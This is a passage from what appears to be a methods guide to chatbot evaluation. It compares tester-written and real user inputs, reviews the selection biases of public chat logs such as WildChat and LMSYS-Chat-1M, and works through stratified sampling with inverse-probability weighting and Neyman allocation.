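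Several things besides the callers changed between the two tests:

- The public often called from noisier places and over worse phone lines.
- Real callers had their own goals, which could include routes the systems did not cover.
- One system ran in Europe, with a less reliable connection than the others, and phone trouble may have kept some calls from reaching System 3.
- Some people may have hung up because their bus had arrived, but the researchers counted every call that ended without an answer as a failure.
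- The researchers left out 138 of the 1,871 public calls because the caller never spoke. Some of those callers may have given up on hearing a machine.

The published breakdown can be used to recalculate the completion rates without hang-ups, the calls that ended without an answer. With these excluded from both tests, System 1 completes 67% of calls among researchers and 74% among the public, System 3 completes 91% and 75%, and System 4 completes 83% and 81%. System 1 now does better with the public than with researchers. The size of the average fall therefore depends heavily on how hang-ups are counted, but System 3 loses its lead to System 4 either way.

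A changed ranking also matters more to anyone choosing a system. If street noise lowered every system's score by ten points, the test scores would be too high, but the best system would still rank first. A transit authority relying on this controlled test would have chosen System 3, and about seven more callers in every hundred would have failed to get a correct answer than with System 4. Confounds that affect one system more than another can also change a ranking, so evaluators should log noise, dropped connections and hang-ups separately for each system.

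### Photographs taken by blind people

An older example of tidy test data comes from visual question answering, in which a program answers a question about a picture. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) reviewed 14 datasets. The pictures came from existing collections or were artificial scenes. The questions came from crowdworkers, laboratory staff or software, and none came from someone who needed to know the answer.

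The researchers built a dataset from VizWiz, a phone app released in 2011. Blind people used it to photograph something, ask a question about it aloud and get an answer, usually from a person. They asked what a tin contained or what temperature an oven was set to, and they couldn't check whether the photo showed it. Ten crowdworkers later tried to answer each question. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half said the photo did not allow an answer. Earlier datasets were generally built on the assumption that every question could be answered. Some recordings also started late or ran on too long, which produced questions such as "oven set to thanks?"

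Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, measured the quality of 39,181 photos from the app. They found that 51.6% had some flaw, 41.0% were blurred, and 14.8% were so poor that crowdworkers could not recognise what they showed.

Three leading models of the time, trained on a popular set of crowdworker questions, scored about 0.14 out of 1 on blind users' questions in VizWiz. After training on VizWiz they scored about 0.47, and people scored 0.75. The photos, questions and answers all differed between the two datasets, so the low initial score can't be attributed to bad photos alone. Gurari and colleagues attribute it mostly to the answers. The models could choose only from the 3,000 most common answers in the crowdworker set, which included only 824 of the 3,000 most common in VizWiz. Models trained only on VizWiz scored just 0.22 or so on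 the crowdworker questions. These scores show that the datasets differ, but not how much harder the blind users' questions were.

Filtering removed many of the messiest inputs from VizWiz, a dataset known for messy inputs. Users had asked 72,205 questions, of which 48,169 came from users who agreed to share them. The researchers then removed photos that might identify someone or cause offence, along with 7,477 questions of fewer than two words. They also corrected the spelling. The final dataset had 31,173 questions.

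Models have improved a lot since then, but photo quality still mattered in a more recent test. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,859 VizWiz photos of household products. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of the products in photos without flaws, 75% in photos with flaws, and 69% in photos with several flaws. Newer models may do better, but a test set made only of clean photos would have hidden this weakness in GPT-4.1. This comparison is closer to a matched one because blind people took all the photos and the task was always to identify a product, though some kinds of product may be harder to photograph well.

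### The same coding task with less information

Holding the task fixed is much easier with language models, because software can send them the same task in many wordings. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) did this with coding agents, models that edit a program's files and run commands by themselves. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that give an agent a problem report from a real software project and use hidden tests to check its solution.

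The researchers compared these reports with 718 real requests from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents. They sorted the content of each request into types. For a bug, the types were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and other context. For a new feature, they were the feature itself, the motivation and other context.

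Most of the real requests (88%) contained only the problem or feature, sometimes with a little context such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark reports. The real requests were also mostly worded casually (87%), while 94% of the benchmark reports were formal.

#### How the variants were built

Kim and colleagues started with 1,229 benchmark tasks. They had a language model remove template headings and boilerplate from the reports, then assign each sentence to one of the types without rewriting it. They kept tasks whose reports contained every type, so that they could later leave out any of them. For 101 bug reports that lacked only the environment, they added those details from the software in which the task runs. This left 403 tasks.

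A language model then rewrote the text in the style most common among the real requests, which was casual, confident and often a direct command. It had to leave code, error messages and file names unchanged. Two people checked samples from every stage, and a second model checked all the tasks and rejected 22. That left 381 tasks, 192 bug fixes and 189 new features. Each task had many variants that shared the same code, hidden tests and correct solution.

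The researchers picked one variant of each task for the main test. About three quarters contained only the problem or feature, and the rest added other context. This selection makes real requests look slightly sparser than they are, because 12% of them contained more.

#### What lowered the success rate

The researchers ran seven models three times on each version. Success rates fell for all seven, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points, with an average drop of 6.4. The success rate fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features.

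To find the cause, the researchers tested four of the models, changing one thing at a time. Rewriting the full report in a casual style, with all its information intact, made no difference on average for bug fixes and lowered success by 1.8 points for new features. None of the eight individual differences in success was statistically significant. The researchers then removed information step by step, in the order of the bug-fix rows below.

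| Information in the request | Share of real requests | Share of benchmark reports | Average change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix: other context | 26.9% | 47.8% | −2 points |
| Bug fix: software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | +1 point |
| Bug fix: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% | −1 point |
| Bug fix: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | −8 points |
| New feature: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | −3 points |

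Removing the desired behaviour clearly hurt all four models. Removing the motivation clearly hurt only one, and its effect on the others could be chance. Telling testers to write casually would therefore probably not make a coding benchmark much more realistic unless they also left out what real users leave out. In the bank customer's message, "card didnt work agian fix it", the failure to mention which card or shop probably does more harm than the spelling, but this is a guess because Kim and colleagues did not test misspellings.

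MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second in the ranking, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the top model and the bottom two kept their places. Its score relative to Qwen's improved by 3.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3). This is weaker evidence than the reversal on the Pittsburgh bus line, because the two models were nearly tied on the realistic requests, at 44.0% and 43.5%, and are only one of 21 possible pairs. The change would still matter to a buyer, because MiMo cost about 6.5 cents per task and Qwen about 16.

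#### Who is missing from the real requests

Kim and colleagues selected the 718 requests from 5,851 sessions. They took only the first message from each session and kept the 1,589 that asked the agent to write new code or fix a bug. They then removed 871, mostly text that a language model or another tool had written, along with messages that contained only a link or a command. These choices were sensible for studying how people word coding requests. But if the target population is everything a coding agent receives, it includes the discarded messages. It also includes questions about how existing code works, which Baumann and colleagues found to be the most common specific kind of request, at 18.2% of all prompts.

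The selection of tasks may also have enlarged the measured drop. The 381 tasks had unusually complete reports, because the researchers needed every type of information to be present. A typical benchmark report contains less information to remove. The hidden tests could also add to the drop. If a request doesn't mention the desired behaviour, an agent can make a reasonable choice that fails the tests, even though a real user might have accepted it or asked for a change.

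Real users often add details later. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt coding tasks from whole conversations, some public and some from a company. In 87.6% of the tasks, the user added, clarified or revised a requirement after the first message. Each task involved at least 100 lines of changed code, and quick fixes may need less discussion. Kim and colleagues tested agents that received only one message, but a short first message may be just the start of a conversation. Kim and colleagues also left out the strongest models available at the time, which may be better at guessing what a user wants.

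The programmers in SWE-chat are not typical either. They chose to install a logging tool and worked on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool's own developers. The tool saves a session only when the programmer saves code, so sessions that people abandoned in frustration are often missing. A language model rated the recorded sessions at an average of 73.2 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if missing, abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the average would fall to 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would fall to 51.2. Evaluators who cannot recover missing sessions can at least make the same calculation.

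### How to run a small comparison

The bank could run a comparison like this on its own chatbot. It might draw 300 messages at random from last quarter's traffic, remove personal details, and have an employee describe what each customer wanted. The description should be a short list of facts or a picture, because a tester would tend to copy the wording of a full sentence. A recruited tester then reads the description and writes a message to the chatbot. This gives the bank two messages for each goal, one from a customer and one from a tester.

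Some messages, such as an empty message or the email chain with the lasagne recipe, will have no recognisable goal. The bank should still send them to the chatbot and report their results separately.

The same version of the chatbot answers both messages. The grader sees the goal and the reply but not the message, and so can't favour the politer writer. Since a model may answer the same message differently each time, the bank should run each message three times and count a success if at least two replies are good, as Kim and colleagues did in their statistical tests.

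The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Customer's wording succeeds | Customer's wording fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester's wording succeeds** | 210 | 45 |
| **Tester's wording fails** | 15 | 30 |

The chatbot succeeds on 85% of the testers' messages and 75% of the customers'. Only the 60 goals with different outcomes show which wording works better. The testers' wording succeeds on 45 of them and the customers' on 15. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur less than twice in 10,000 times if both wordings were equally likely to succeed on these goals. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates is about 5 to 15 percentage points. With two unrelated sets of 300 messages and the same success rates, it would be about 4 to 16, so matching the goals makes the estimate more precise.

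This measures only first messages. To see how people behave over a whole conversation, the bank should also let testers use the chatbot freely and compare their conversations with those of customers. Useful things to record include:

- the number of words in each message and which necessary facts it contains
- the number of turns, and how often people repeat themselves or ask for a human
- empty messages and abandoned conversations, each counted separately from other failures
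- the device, the time of day and any technical fault
- what the person was trying to do, since testers may choose different goals from customers

To find out whether a ranking holds for both testers and customers, the bank sends the same 600 messages to a second chatbot. The shift is the first chatbot's lead on the testers' wording minus its lead on the customers' wording. If the first chatbot leads by 4 points with testers and trails by 3 with customers, the shift is 7 points. To get an interval for the shift, the bank can draw 300 goals at random from its 300, allowing repeats, recalculate the shift, and do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If one tester wrote many of the messages, the bank should draw whole testers instead of single goals, because one person's messages resemble each other. Kim and colleagues drew whole software projects for the same reason.

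If the interval excludes zero, the wording affects the comparison between the chatbots, but the winner may still be the same on both wordings. To find out, the bank has to look at the lead on each wording separately, and it should buy the chatbot that leads on the customers' wording. It should also choose the pair of chatbots before seeing any results, since anyone who checks enough pairs will find a reversal by chance. Kim and colleagues' interval was 6.6 points wide even with 381 tasks, so 300 goals would probably miss a shift of two or three points.

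## Choosing a public chat log and knowing its biases

The bank already has customers to compare its testers with. A developer who has not launched yet, or a researcher without access to a company's records, can instead use a public chat log, which is a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot. These logs contain many of the rude, garbled and puzzling messages that recruited testers rarely send. But the way each log's users were gathered affects what they typed.

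### How the conversations were collected

WildChat offered free use of OpenAI's GPT models on a public web page. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes how visitors needed no OpenAI account but had to click through two pop-up notices, the second of which included the words "I agree that my data may be published or shared." The first release has about a million conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

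*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, held between April and August 2023. They came from a demonstration site for Vicuna, an open model, and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on models. Visitors did not pay or register, and they consented by accepting the terms of use. Zheng and colleagues say most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Nearly half the conversations were with one version of Vicuna, because the site offered Vicuna by default.

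ToxicChat is a small, carefully labelled set of 10,166 messages from the same Vicuna site. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TOXICCHAT*, sampled opening messages from two weeks in spring 2023 and removed non-English inputs and anything they considered uninformative or noisy. Software screened out messages that were very unlikely to be toxic, and four of the researchers labelled the rest as toxic or not.

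Other logs consist of conversations that people chose to publish afterwards. ShareGPT was a website for posting ChatGPT conversations, and researchers still use copies of about 94,000 of them. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude by searching web archives for public links. They argue that people on sites like WildChat may behave better than usual because they know someone is recording them, while people who share a conversation later were not performing for researchers when they typed it.

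That is an advantage, but it adds another kind of selection, because someone decided that each finished conversation was worth showing. The maintainer of *sharetrawl*, a larger collection that extends ShareChat, writes that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". The customer with the failed card would probably not post the conversation unless the chatbot's answer was extremely bad.

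### How often a moderation tool flags each log

OpenAI's moderation tool is a classifier that flags sexual, violent, hateful and similar text. WildChat's creators ran it on their own log and several other datasets, and Yan and colleagues later ran it on ShareChat. The table gives the percentage of user turns (single messages) that the tool flagged.

| Dataset | Who wrote the user turns | Flagged |
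|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Employees of a software company | 0.00% |
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% |
| ShareGPT | People who posted their conversations | 0.16% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers helping to build an open chatbot | 0.53% |
| ShareChat | People who shared a public link | 2.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free demonstration site | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free site, without an OpenAI account | 6.05% |

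The LMSYS-Chat-1M rate comes from a sample of 1,000 examples, so chance could have moved it by about one percentage point either way. The tool flagged 3.65% of all 1.5 million English user turns in that log (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*).

The order mostly matches how each dataset was made. Company employees wrote Dolly's examples, much as fifty employees wrote the bank's evaluation set, and the tool would flag almost none of Dolly's examples. Open Assistant's volunteers wanted the project to succeed. The highest rates come from sites where anonymous strangers could type whatever they liked for free.

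Collection method does not explain all the differences in rate, though. ShareGPT and ShareChat both contain conversations that people shared afterwards, but ShareChat's rate is 18 times as high. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations alone have a rate of 2.8%, so its other chatbots are not the reason. The difference might come from the years covered, the people who shared, earlier cleaning of the ShareGPT copies or changes to the moderation tool. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both ShareChat and WildChat, similarly warns that any contrast between the two mixes differences in collection, geography and model version.

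None of these percentages is the true rate for chatbots in general. People whose ChatGPT accounts might be banned for a request have a good reason to make it on an anonymous site instead, which pushes WildChat's rate up. The consent notice may push it down by putting off people with something private to ask. When users choose which conversations to share afterwards, they leave out those that would embarrass them, but they can also favour shocking ones. Companies' usage reports don't reliably give the true rate either, since *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests they may count erotic conversations under broader categories such as content creation.

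The rate also depends on which chatbot people used. Zeng and colleagues compared 24 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that the share of conversations with a harassing or hateful user message ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of the variation was present in users' opening messages, before the model had replied. The rate in opening messages differed 15-fold between the highest and lowest models, even after the researchers removed duplicates, compared with about 7-fold for messages that followed a reply. Some models evidently attracted rougher users, or users sent those models rougher prompts. Anyone who takes messages from this log for a bank should therefore check which models they were written for.

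### What a flag does and doesn't measure

Flagged messages are often not hostile. In WildChat, 88.51% of flagged user turns are sexual, and many of these are probably requests for erotic stories from people who want the chatbot to succeed. Such requests matter to a company that forbids them, but they are weak evidence of how often users insult a chatbot or try to trick it.

Zeng and colleagues examined 223 messages that the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate but that contained none of the insults, threats or other phrases on their own list. A language model classified only 8.1% of them as aimed at the chatbot. Most of the others were requests for offensive content, such as a racist joke.

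Hostile messages can also go unflagged because their wording is harmless. For example, a man who wants his former wife's address may write a polite message. Lin and colleagues labelled 1.75% of their messages as jailbreaking (attempts to trick a chatbot into dropping its safety rules). OpenAI's tool caught only about a tenth of those.

The tool missed most of the other toxic messages too. Lin and colleagues judged 7.10% of ToxicChat to be toxic. The tool found 11.7% of those messages, and 84.3% of its flags were correct, so it would have flagged only about 1% of the dataset. OpenAI has updated the tool since 2023, so these figures may not describe the current version.

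Flag rates differ between classifiers. The *sharetrawl* collection has labels from four classifiers, which flagged between 1.69% and 4.80% of the turns they scored, although they did not all score the same turns. A separate check of whole conversations flagged 6.15%, mostly for misinformation, which OpenAI's tool does not screen for.

None of these tools checks for careless or bizarre inputs. An evaluator who wants to know how common they are in a log has to read a random sample and count them. If 60 out of 300 messages are careless, the 95% confidence interval for the share of careless messages in the whole log is about 15% to 25%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

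### Estimating what two classifiers both missed

WildChat also used Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, which flagged 8.12% of user turns. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%, so 10.44% of user turns were flagged by at least one of them.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 3.73 / 6.05, or about 62%, of the turns that OpenAI's tool flagged. If it also caught 62% of all toxic turns, the total would be:

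8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73% ≈ 13%

WildChat reports the three percentages but not this estimate, which rests on two doubtful assumptions: that the classifiers miss toxic turns independently, and that every flag is correct. Both classifiers probably catch blatant obscenity and miss subtle threats, which would make 13% too low. False flags tend to make the estimate too high, because they add to each classifier's total but often not to the overlap. WildChat counts a turn as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1 out of 1, a low threshold that probably let in many false flags.

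The data from Zeng and colleagues show how much false flags matter. Their phrase list flagged 31,755 user turns, the moderation tool's harassment and hate categories flagged 16,484, and both flagged 3,240. From these counts, the fish formula gives an estimate of 10.8% of all user turns. But when a language model checked samples, only about 40% of the list's flags were genuine, along with 8.1% of those from the moderation tool alone and 35% of those from both. Correcting all three counts lowers the estimate to 1.6%. WildChat's 13% could be wrong by a similar factor, so it isn't a reliable toxicity rate for the log. It mainly serves as a reminder that two classifiers can both miss the same message.

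### Scripts and heavy users

Some of the users in these logs are computer programs. Yan and colleagues report that the average user turn in WildChat-4.8M is 1,993 tokens (words or parts of words) long, compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 135 in ShareChat. Few people type messages of well over a thousand words. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later part of WildChat-4.8M, caused by many prompts that used identical templates for jobs such as translation, apparently because someone had connected software to the free site.

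A few internet addresses can account for much of a chat log. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that had each sent more than 161 conversations or looked like shared networks. These were less than 0.2% of the addresses but had sent 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the release. An evaluator who picks conversations at random will therefore draw many from a few addresses, and may need to sample by user as well.

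Even WildChat's human users are unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that they most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. By the end of the period studied, 55.3% of WildChat conversations asked the chatbot to write text, compared with 11.6% on Copilot. Simple factual questions accounted for 16.6% on WildChat and 49.2% on Copilot. Most people who contact a bank's help chatbot probably want a fact, so WildChat's mix of tasks would not match the bank's well.

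### What cleaning removes

The standard version of WildChat-4.8M omits most of the toxic conversations in the original log. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset's creators removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the original, leaving 3.20 million. That share is far higher than the 6.05% in the earlier table, but the two figures cover different periods. The earlier figure also counts single messages, whereas one toxic message can be enough for a whole conversation to count as toxic. Researchers can apply for access to a fuller version.

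The cleaning is also incomplete. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story-writing in WildChat, still found plenty of erotic, explicit and toxic material in the released data. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the standard version is complete or clean.

Researchers then apply filters of their own, usually for good reasons:

- Suh and colleagues wanted to train a language model to imitate users. They cut 1,016,665 English conversations from WildChat-4.8M to 247,830, removing about three quarters.
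- *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) drops conversations with only one user message, those with common template openings, and any that mention four characters from a particular video game. The last rule removes the output of one very prolific user.
- *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) removes conversations that the chatbot refused immediately, often because the input was invalid, as well as those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. It then samples 100,000 of the rest.
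- Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 difficult prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M by having language models score prompts for how well they would test a chatbot. They note that this filters out trivial and ambiguous prompts.

The third set of rules removes many hostile, careless and bizarre inputs. A study of substantive conversations may not need those inputs, but an evaluator who reuses the 100,000 conversations to estimate a failure rate would miss many of the inputs most likely to cause failures. A benchmark filtered this way may still be described as a set of real user prompts, so the evaluator should look for the filtering rules, which are often in an appendix.

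Privacy rules also remove inputs. Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M but tried to remove any that contained personal information. This protects users, but it can remove conversations with careless users, such as a bank customer who pastes in a full card number.

Choosing which turns to keep has a similar effect. Zeng and colleagues' phrase list flagged jailbreaks and other pressure on the chatbot in 1.14% of opening messages but only 0.53% of second messages. Insults, threats and swearing rose from 0.84% of opening messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages, apparently because users grew frustrated. These are raw counts with many false flags, but the pattern is plausible. A set of opening messages, such as ToxicChat, probably contains too many prepared attacks and too few angry users.

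### Why a million conversations can be worth 32

As with the bank's test, more data would not remove the selection bias in a chat log. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that splits the error of any sample into three parts:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the rate in the log minus the true rate. Here f is the share of all conversations that the log contains, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which equals √(p(1 − p)) for a true rate p. The symbol ρ is the correlation, across all conversations, between being in the log and having the outcome. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero, and it averages exactly zero over repeated samples.

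In a hypothetical example, people hold a billion conversations with chatbots, and 3% are toxic. A log captures a million of these conversations, and 6% of those are toxic.

1. The log contains one conversation in a thousand, so f = 0.001 and √((1 − f) / f) is about 31.6.
2. The standard deviation is √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.171.
3. The error is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03.
4. The correlation must therefore be 0.03 / (31.6 × 0.171), or about 0.0056.

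A tiny correlation of 0.0056 arises if a toxic conversation has a 1 in 500 chance of entering the log and any other conversation has about a 1 in 1,030 chance. A free, anonymous website could easily make toxic conversations twice as likely as others to enter the log.

The evaluator can compare the log with a random sample by finding the random sample size that would give the same typical error, 3 percentage points. A random sample of n conversations has a typical error of σ / √n. Setting this equal to 0.03 gives n = 0.0291 / 0.0009, or about 32. The million conversations therefore estimate the toxicity rate about as accurately as 32 random ones would.

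An analyst who treated the log as a random sample would overestimate its reliability, reporting a 95% confidence interval of 5.95% to 6.05% when the true value is 3%. Meng warns that in such cases, more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer. In his example from the 2016 US presidential election, he applies the bias he found in one large survey. With that bias, answers from about 2.3 million voters would have estimated Donald Trump's share of the vote about as well as a random sample of 400.

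Size does help when a sample includes nearly everyone. A sample of 99% of the population will be almost exactly right even if its selection is somewhat biased, and *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) suggests that this is why people mistakenly assume that any very large sample must be nearly right. In the invented example, a log with half of all conversations and the same correlation would be wrong by only about 0.1 percentage points. But public chat logs contain only a tiny fraction of all conversations.

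An evaluator normally can't calculate ρ, because that requires knowing the true rate, but can still use the identity to work out how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a result. The figure of 32 applies only to the toxicity rate. The same log might estimate something else quite accurately, such as the share of messages without capital letters, if that had little to do with who used the site. The log would also contain about 60,000 toxic conversations to study, whereas a random sample of 32 would probably contain one or none.

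### Logs of agents that use tools

Most of these logs show people chatting with a model that only writes text. Researchers have also begun to publish logs of agents at work, and nearly all the large ones are about programming.

Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 runs of coding agents on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The logs include the developers' requests, the agents' reasoning and 28 million tool calls, such as viewing a file or running a test. Anyone can view these logs for public projects, so the researchers did not need each developer to opt in, and they kept runs that failed. By contrast, the researchers say, Baumann and colleagues' opt-in collection, SWE-chat, favours successful sessions.

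AgentLogs leaves out private projects, agents running on a developer's own computer, and projects with fewer than ten stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Only about 2% of the projects searched had used the agents, and nearly all the runs used GitHub's own Copilot agent. Developers also know that anyone can read their requests, so they may be more polite and careful than in private. In one two-week period, an otherwise rare kind of automatic review request produced 35,080 runs. These make up 5.5% of the dataset, and an evaluator should probably put them in a separate stratum.

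*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory, and left in public projects. In both sources, developers chose to record their sessions, so combining them adds variety but doesn't remove the selection bias. For agents that do other kinds of work, *sharetrawl* includes 2,126 shared conversations with Manus, a general-purpose agent.

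### Which log suits which question

| Question | Where to start | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How do people word everyday requests? | WildChat, after separating out scripts | Heavy users and writing tasks are over-represented |
| What kinds of hostile input do chatbots receive? | LMSYS-Chat-1M, or the fuller version of WildChat | Many attacks are copies of a few templates, and their frequency reflects the site |
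| Does a moderation tool work on chatbot messages? | ToxicChat | English opening messages from 2023, with noisy ones removed |
| How do long conversations with commercial chatbots develop? | ShareChat or *sharetrawl* | People chose which conversations to show |
| How do coding agents fail? | AgentLogs | Public projects only, and almost entirely one agent |
| How do developers work with an agent on their own computers? | SWE-chat | Abandoned sessions are often missing |
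| How often will a particular product fail? | The product's own deployment traffic | No public log has the same users and tasks |

Age matters for every log in the table. People in 2023 were writing for much weaker models, and later messages in a conversation respond to those models' outputs. Developers also train models on public logs. A model trained on WildChat may do unusually well on WildChat prompts, so an evaluator should ask the developer whether the log was in the training data, or choose conversations dated after the model's training data ends.

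If the bank has to test its chatbot before launch, it can draw messages about money from two logs with different collection methods, such as WildChat and ShareChat. If the chatbot fails on 4% of one sample and 2% of the other, the bank should report the rate for each log rather than an average. The true rate for its customers may fall outside that range, because both logs could lack the same kinds of customer. If a rival chatbot does worse on both samples, the bank has somewhat better evidence for its choice. It can check that choice against its own traffic after launch.

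## Sampling rare inputs more often and correcting for it

Once its chatbot is in use, the bank can draw an evaluation set from the messages users send. A random sample would have the right mix of messages, but nearly all of them would be ordinary. With the first section's invented figures, 10,000 random messages would include only about 100 hostile ones, and the chatbot would fail on about ten of those. Ten failures are too few for the bank to learn much about how the chatbot handles abuse.

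The bank can instead test hostile messages at a higher rate than ordinary ones, then count each hostile message for less when it calculates the overall failure rate. Survey statisticians have long done this. Montaquila and Kalton's *Sampling from Finite Populations* gives the example of business surveys, which sample large firms at higher rates than small ones and sometimes include all of the largest. Social media companies use the same method to estimate how much of what people see breaks their rules.

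### The procedure

1. State the target population. For the bank, this might be every message to the chatbot last quarter, as a stand-in for next quarter.
2. Sort all of that traffic into strata, using only information that exists for every message, such as its length, the age of the account or a classifier's score.
3. Decide how many messages to test from each stratum, and draw that many at random.
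4. Record each message's chance of selection at the time of the draw. If the bank retrains its classifier in August, the messages it drew in July keep the chances they had under the old one.
5. Test the messages and weight the results by those chances.

Suppose for now that the bank can sort its messages into ordinary, careless and hostile without error. In stratum h, let N_h be the number of messages in the traffic, n_h the number tested and f_h the number of failures found. If the traffic contains N messages in total, the stratified estimator is:

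estimated failure rate = Σ (N_h / N) × (f_h / n_h)

The bank multiplies the failure rate it found in each stratum by that stratum's share of the traffic, then adds up the results.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, or inverse-probability estimator, also works when every message has its own chance of selection:

estimated failure rate = (1 / N) × Σ (y_i / π_i)

The sum runs over the tested messages. For message i, y_i is 1 if the chatbot failed and 0 if it didn't, and π_i is the message's chance of entering the sample. Montaquila and Kalton show that the sampling weight must be 1 / π_i for every message to count exactly once on average over many repeated samples. Message i enters only a fraction π_i of those samples and contributes nothing to the rest. In a stratified sample, each message in stratum h has the same chance, n_h / N_h, so the two formulas give the same answer.

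Suppose the bank received a million messages last quarter and tested about 10,000 of them, with these results:

| Stratum | Messages | Tested | Sampling weight | Failures found | Estimated failures in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950,000 | 7,774 | 122.2 | 8 | 978 |
| Careless | 40,000 | 1,450 | 27.6 | 29 | 800 |
| Hostile | 10,000 | 777 | 12.9 | 78 | 1,004 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,001 | | 115 | 2,782 |

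The weighted estimate is 0.278%, close to the true rate of 0.275%. An analyst who forgot the weights would divide 115 by 10,001 and report 1.15%, about four times the true rate.

### How many tests each stratum should get

The test counts in that table come from Neyman allocation, which gives the smallest standard error for the overall failure rate from a fixed number of tests. It sets n_h in proportion to N_h × S_h, where S_h is the standard deviation of the results within the stratum. For pass/fail results, S_h is √(r_h × (1 − r_h)), where r_h is the stratum's failure rate. A stratum therefore gets more tests if it is large or if its results are hard to predict. The chatbot nearly always handles ordinary messages correctly, so each extra test on an ordinary message adds little information.

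With the bank's figures, multiplying each stratum's share of traffic by its standard deviation gives 0.0300 for ordinary messages, 0.0056 for careless ones and 0.0030 for hostile ones. These strata therefore get 77.7%, 14.5% and 7.8% of the tests. The standard error of the overall estimate is:

standard error = √( Σ (N_h / N)² × r_h × (1 − r_h) / n_h )

The next table compares Neyman allocation with two simpler choices. Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the tests equal to its share of the traffic, and equal allocation splits the tests evenly. Standard errors are in percentage points.

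| Allocation of 10,000 tests | Ordinary | Careless | Hostile | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, hostile rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,500 | 400 | 100 | 0.051 | 3.0 |
| Neyman | 7,774 | 1,450 | 777 | 0.039 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.053 | 0.5 |

Neyman allocation would reduce the standard error of the overall failure rate by about a quarter, which is a fairly small gain. It would improve the estimate for the hostile group much more, narrowing the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on hostile messages from about 4% to 16% under proportional allocation to about 8% to 12%. Under proportional allocation, the bank would need about 77,700 tests in total to test 777 hostile messages.

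Equal allocation is best for studying hostile messages but slightly worse than proportional allocation for estimating the overall failure rate, because it tests too few ordinary messages, which cause about a third of all failures. The bank therefore has to decide which figure it needs most before it divides up the tests. If an expert has to grade the replies to hostile messages, at four times the usual cost per test, the most precise design for a given budget halves the ratio of hostile tests to other tests, because each group's allocation is divided by the square root of its cost per test.

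Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates, which the bank is trying to find out. The usual solution is to estimate them from a small pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking the outputs of language models, tests ten items from each stratum and uses the results to divide up the remaining tests. It adds half a success and half a failure to each stratum's count, because a stratum with no failures in the pilot would otherwise have an estimated standard deviation of zero and get no more tests.

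A pilot of ten tests per stratum would be too small for the bank. It would typically see no failures among the ordinary or careless messages and one among the hostile ones. After the adjustment, ordinary messages would seem to fail 4.5% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the final allocation would be nearly proportional, at about 9,420, 410 and 170 tests. With a pilot of 300 per stratum, the bank would typically see 0, 6 and 30 failures and end up running about 7,710, 1,410 and 880 tests, including the pilot. The standard error would still be 0.039 points, because small departures from the ideal allocation barely affect it.

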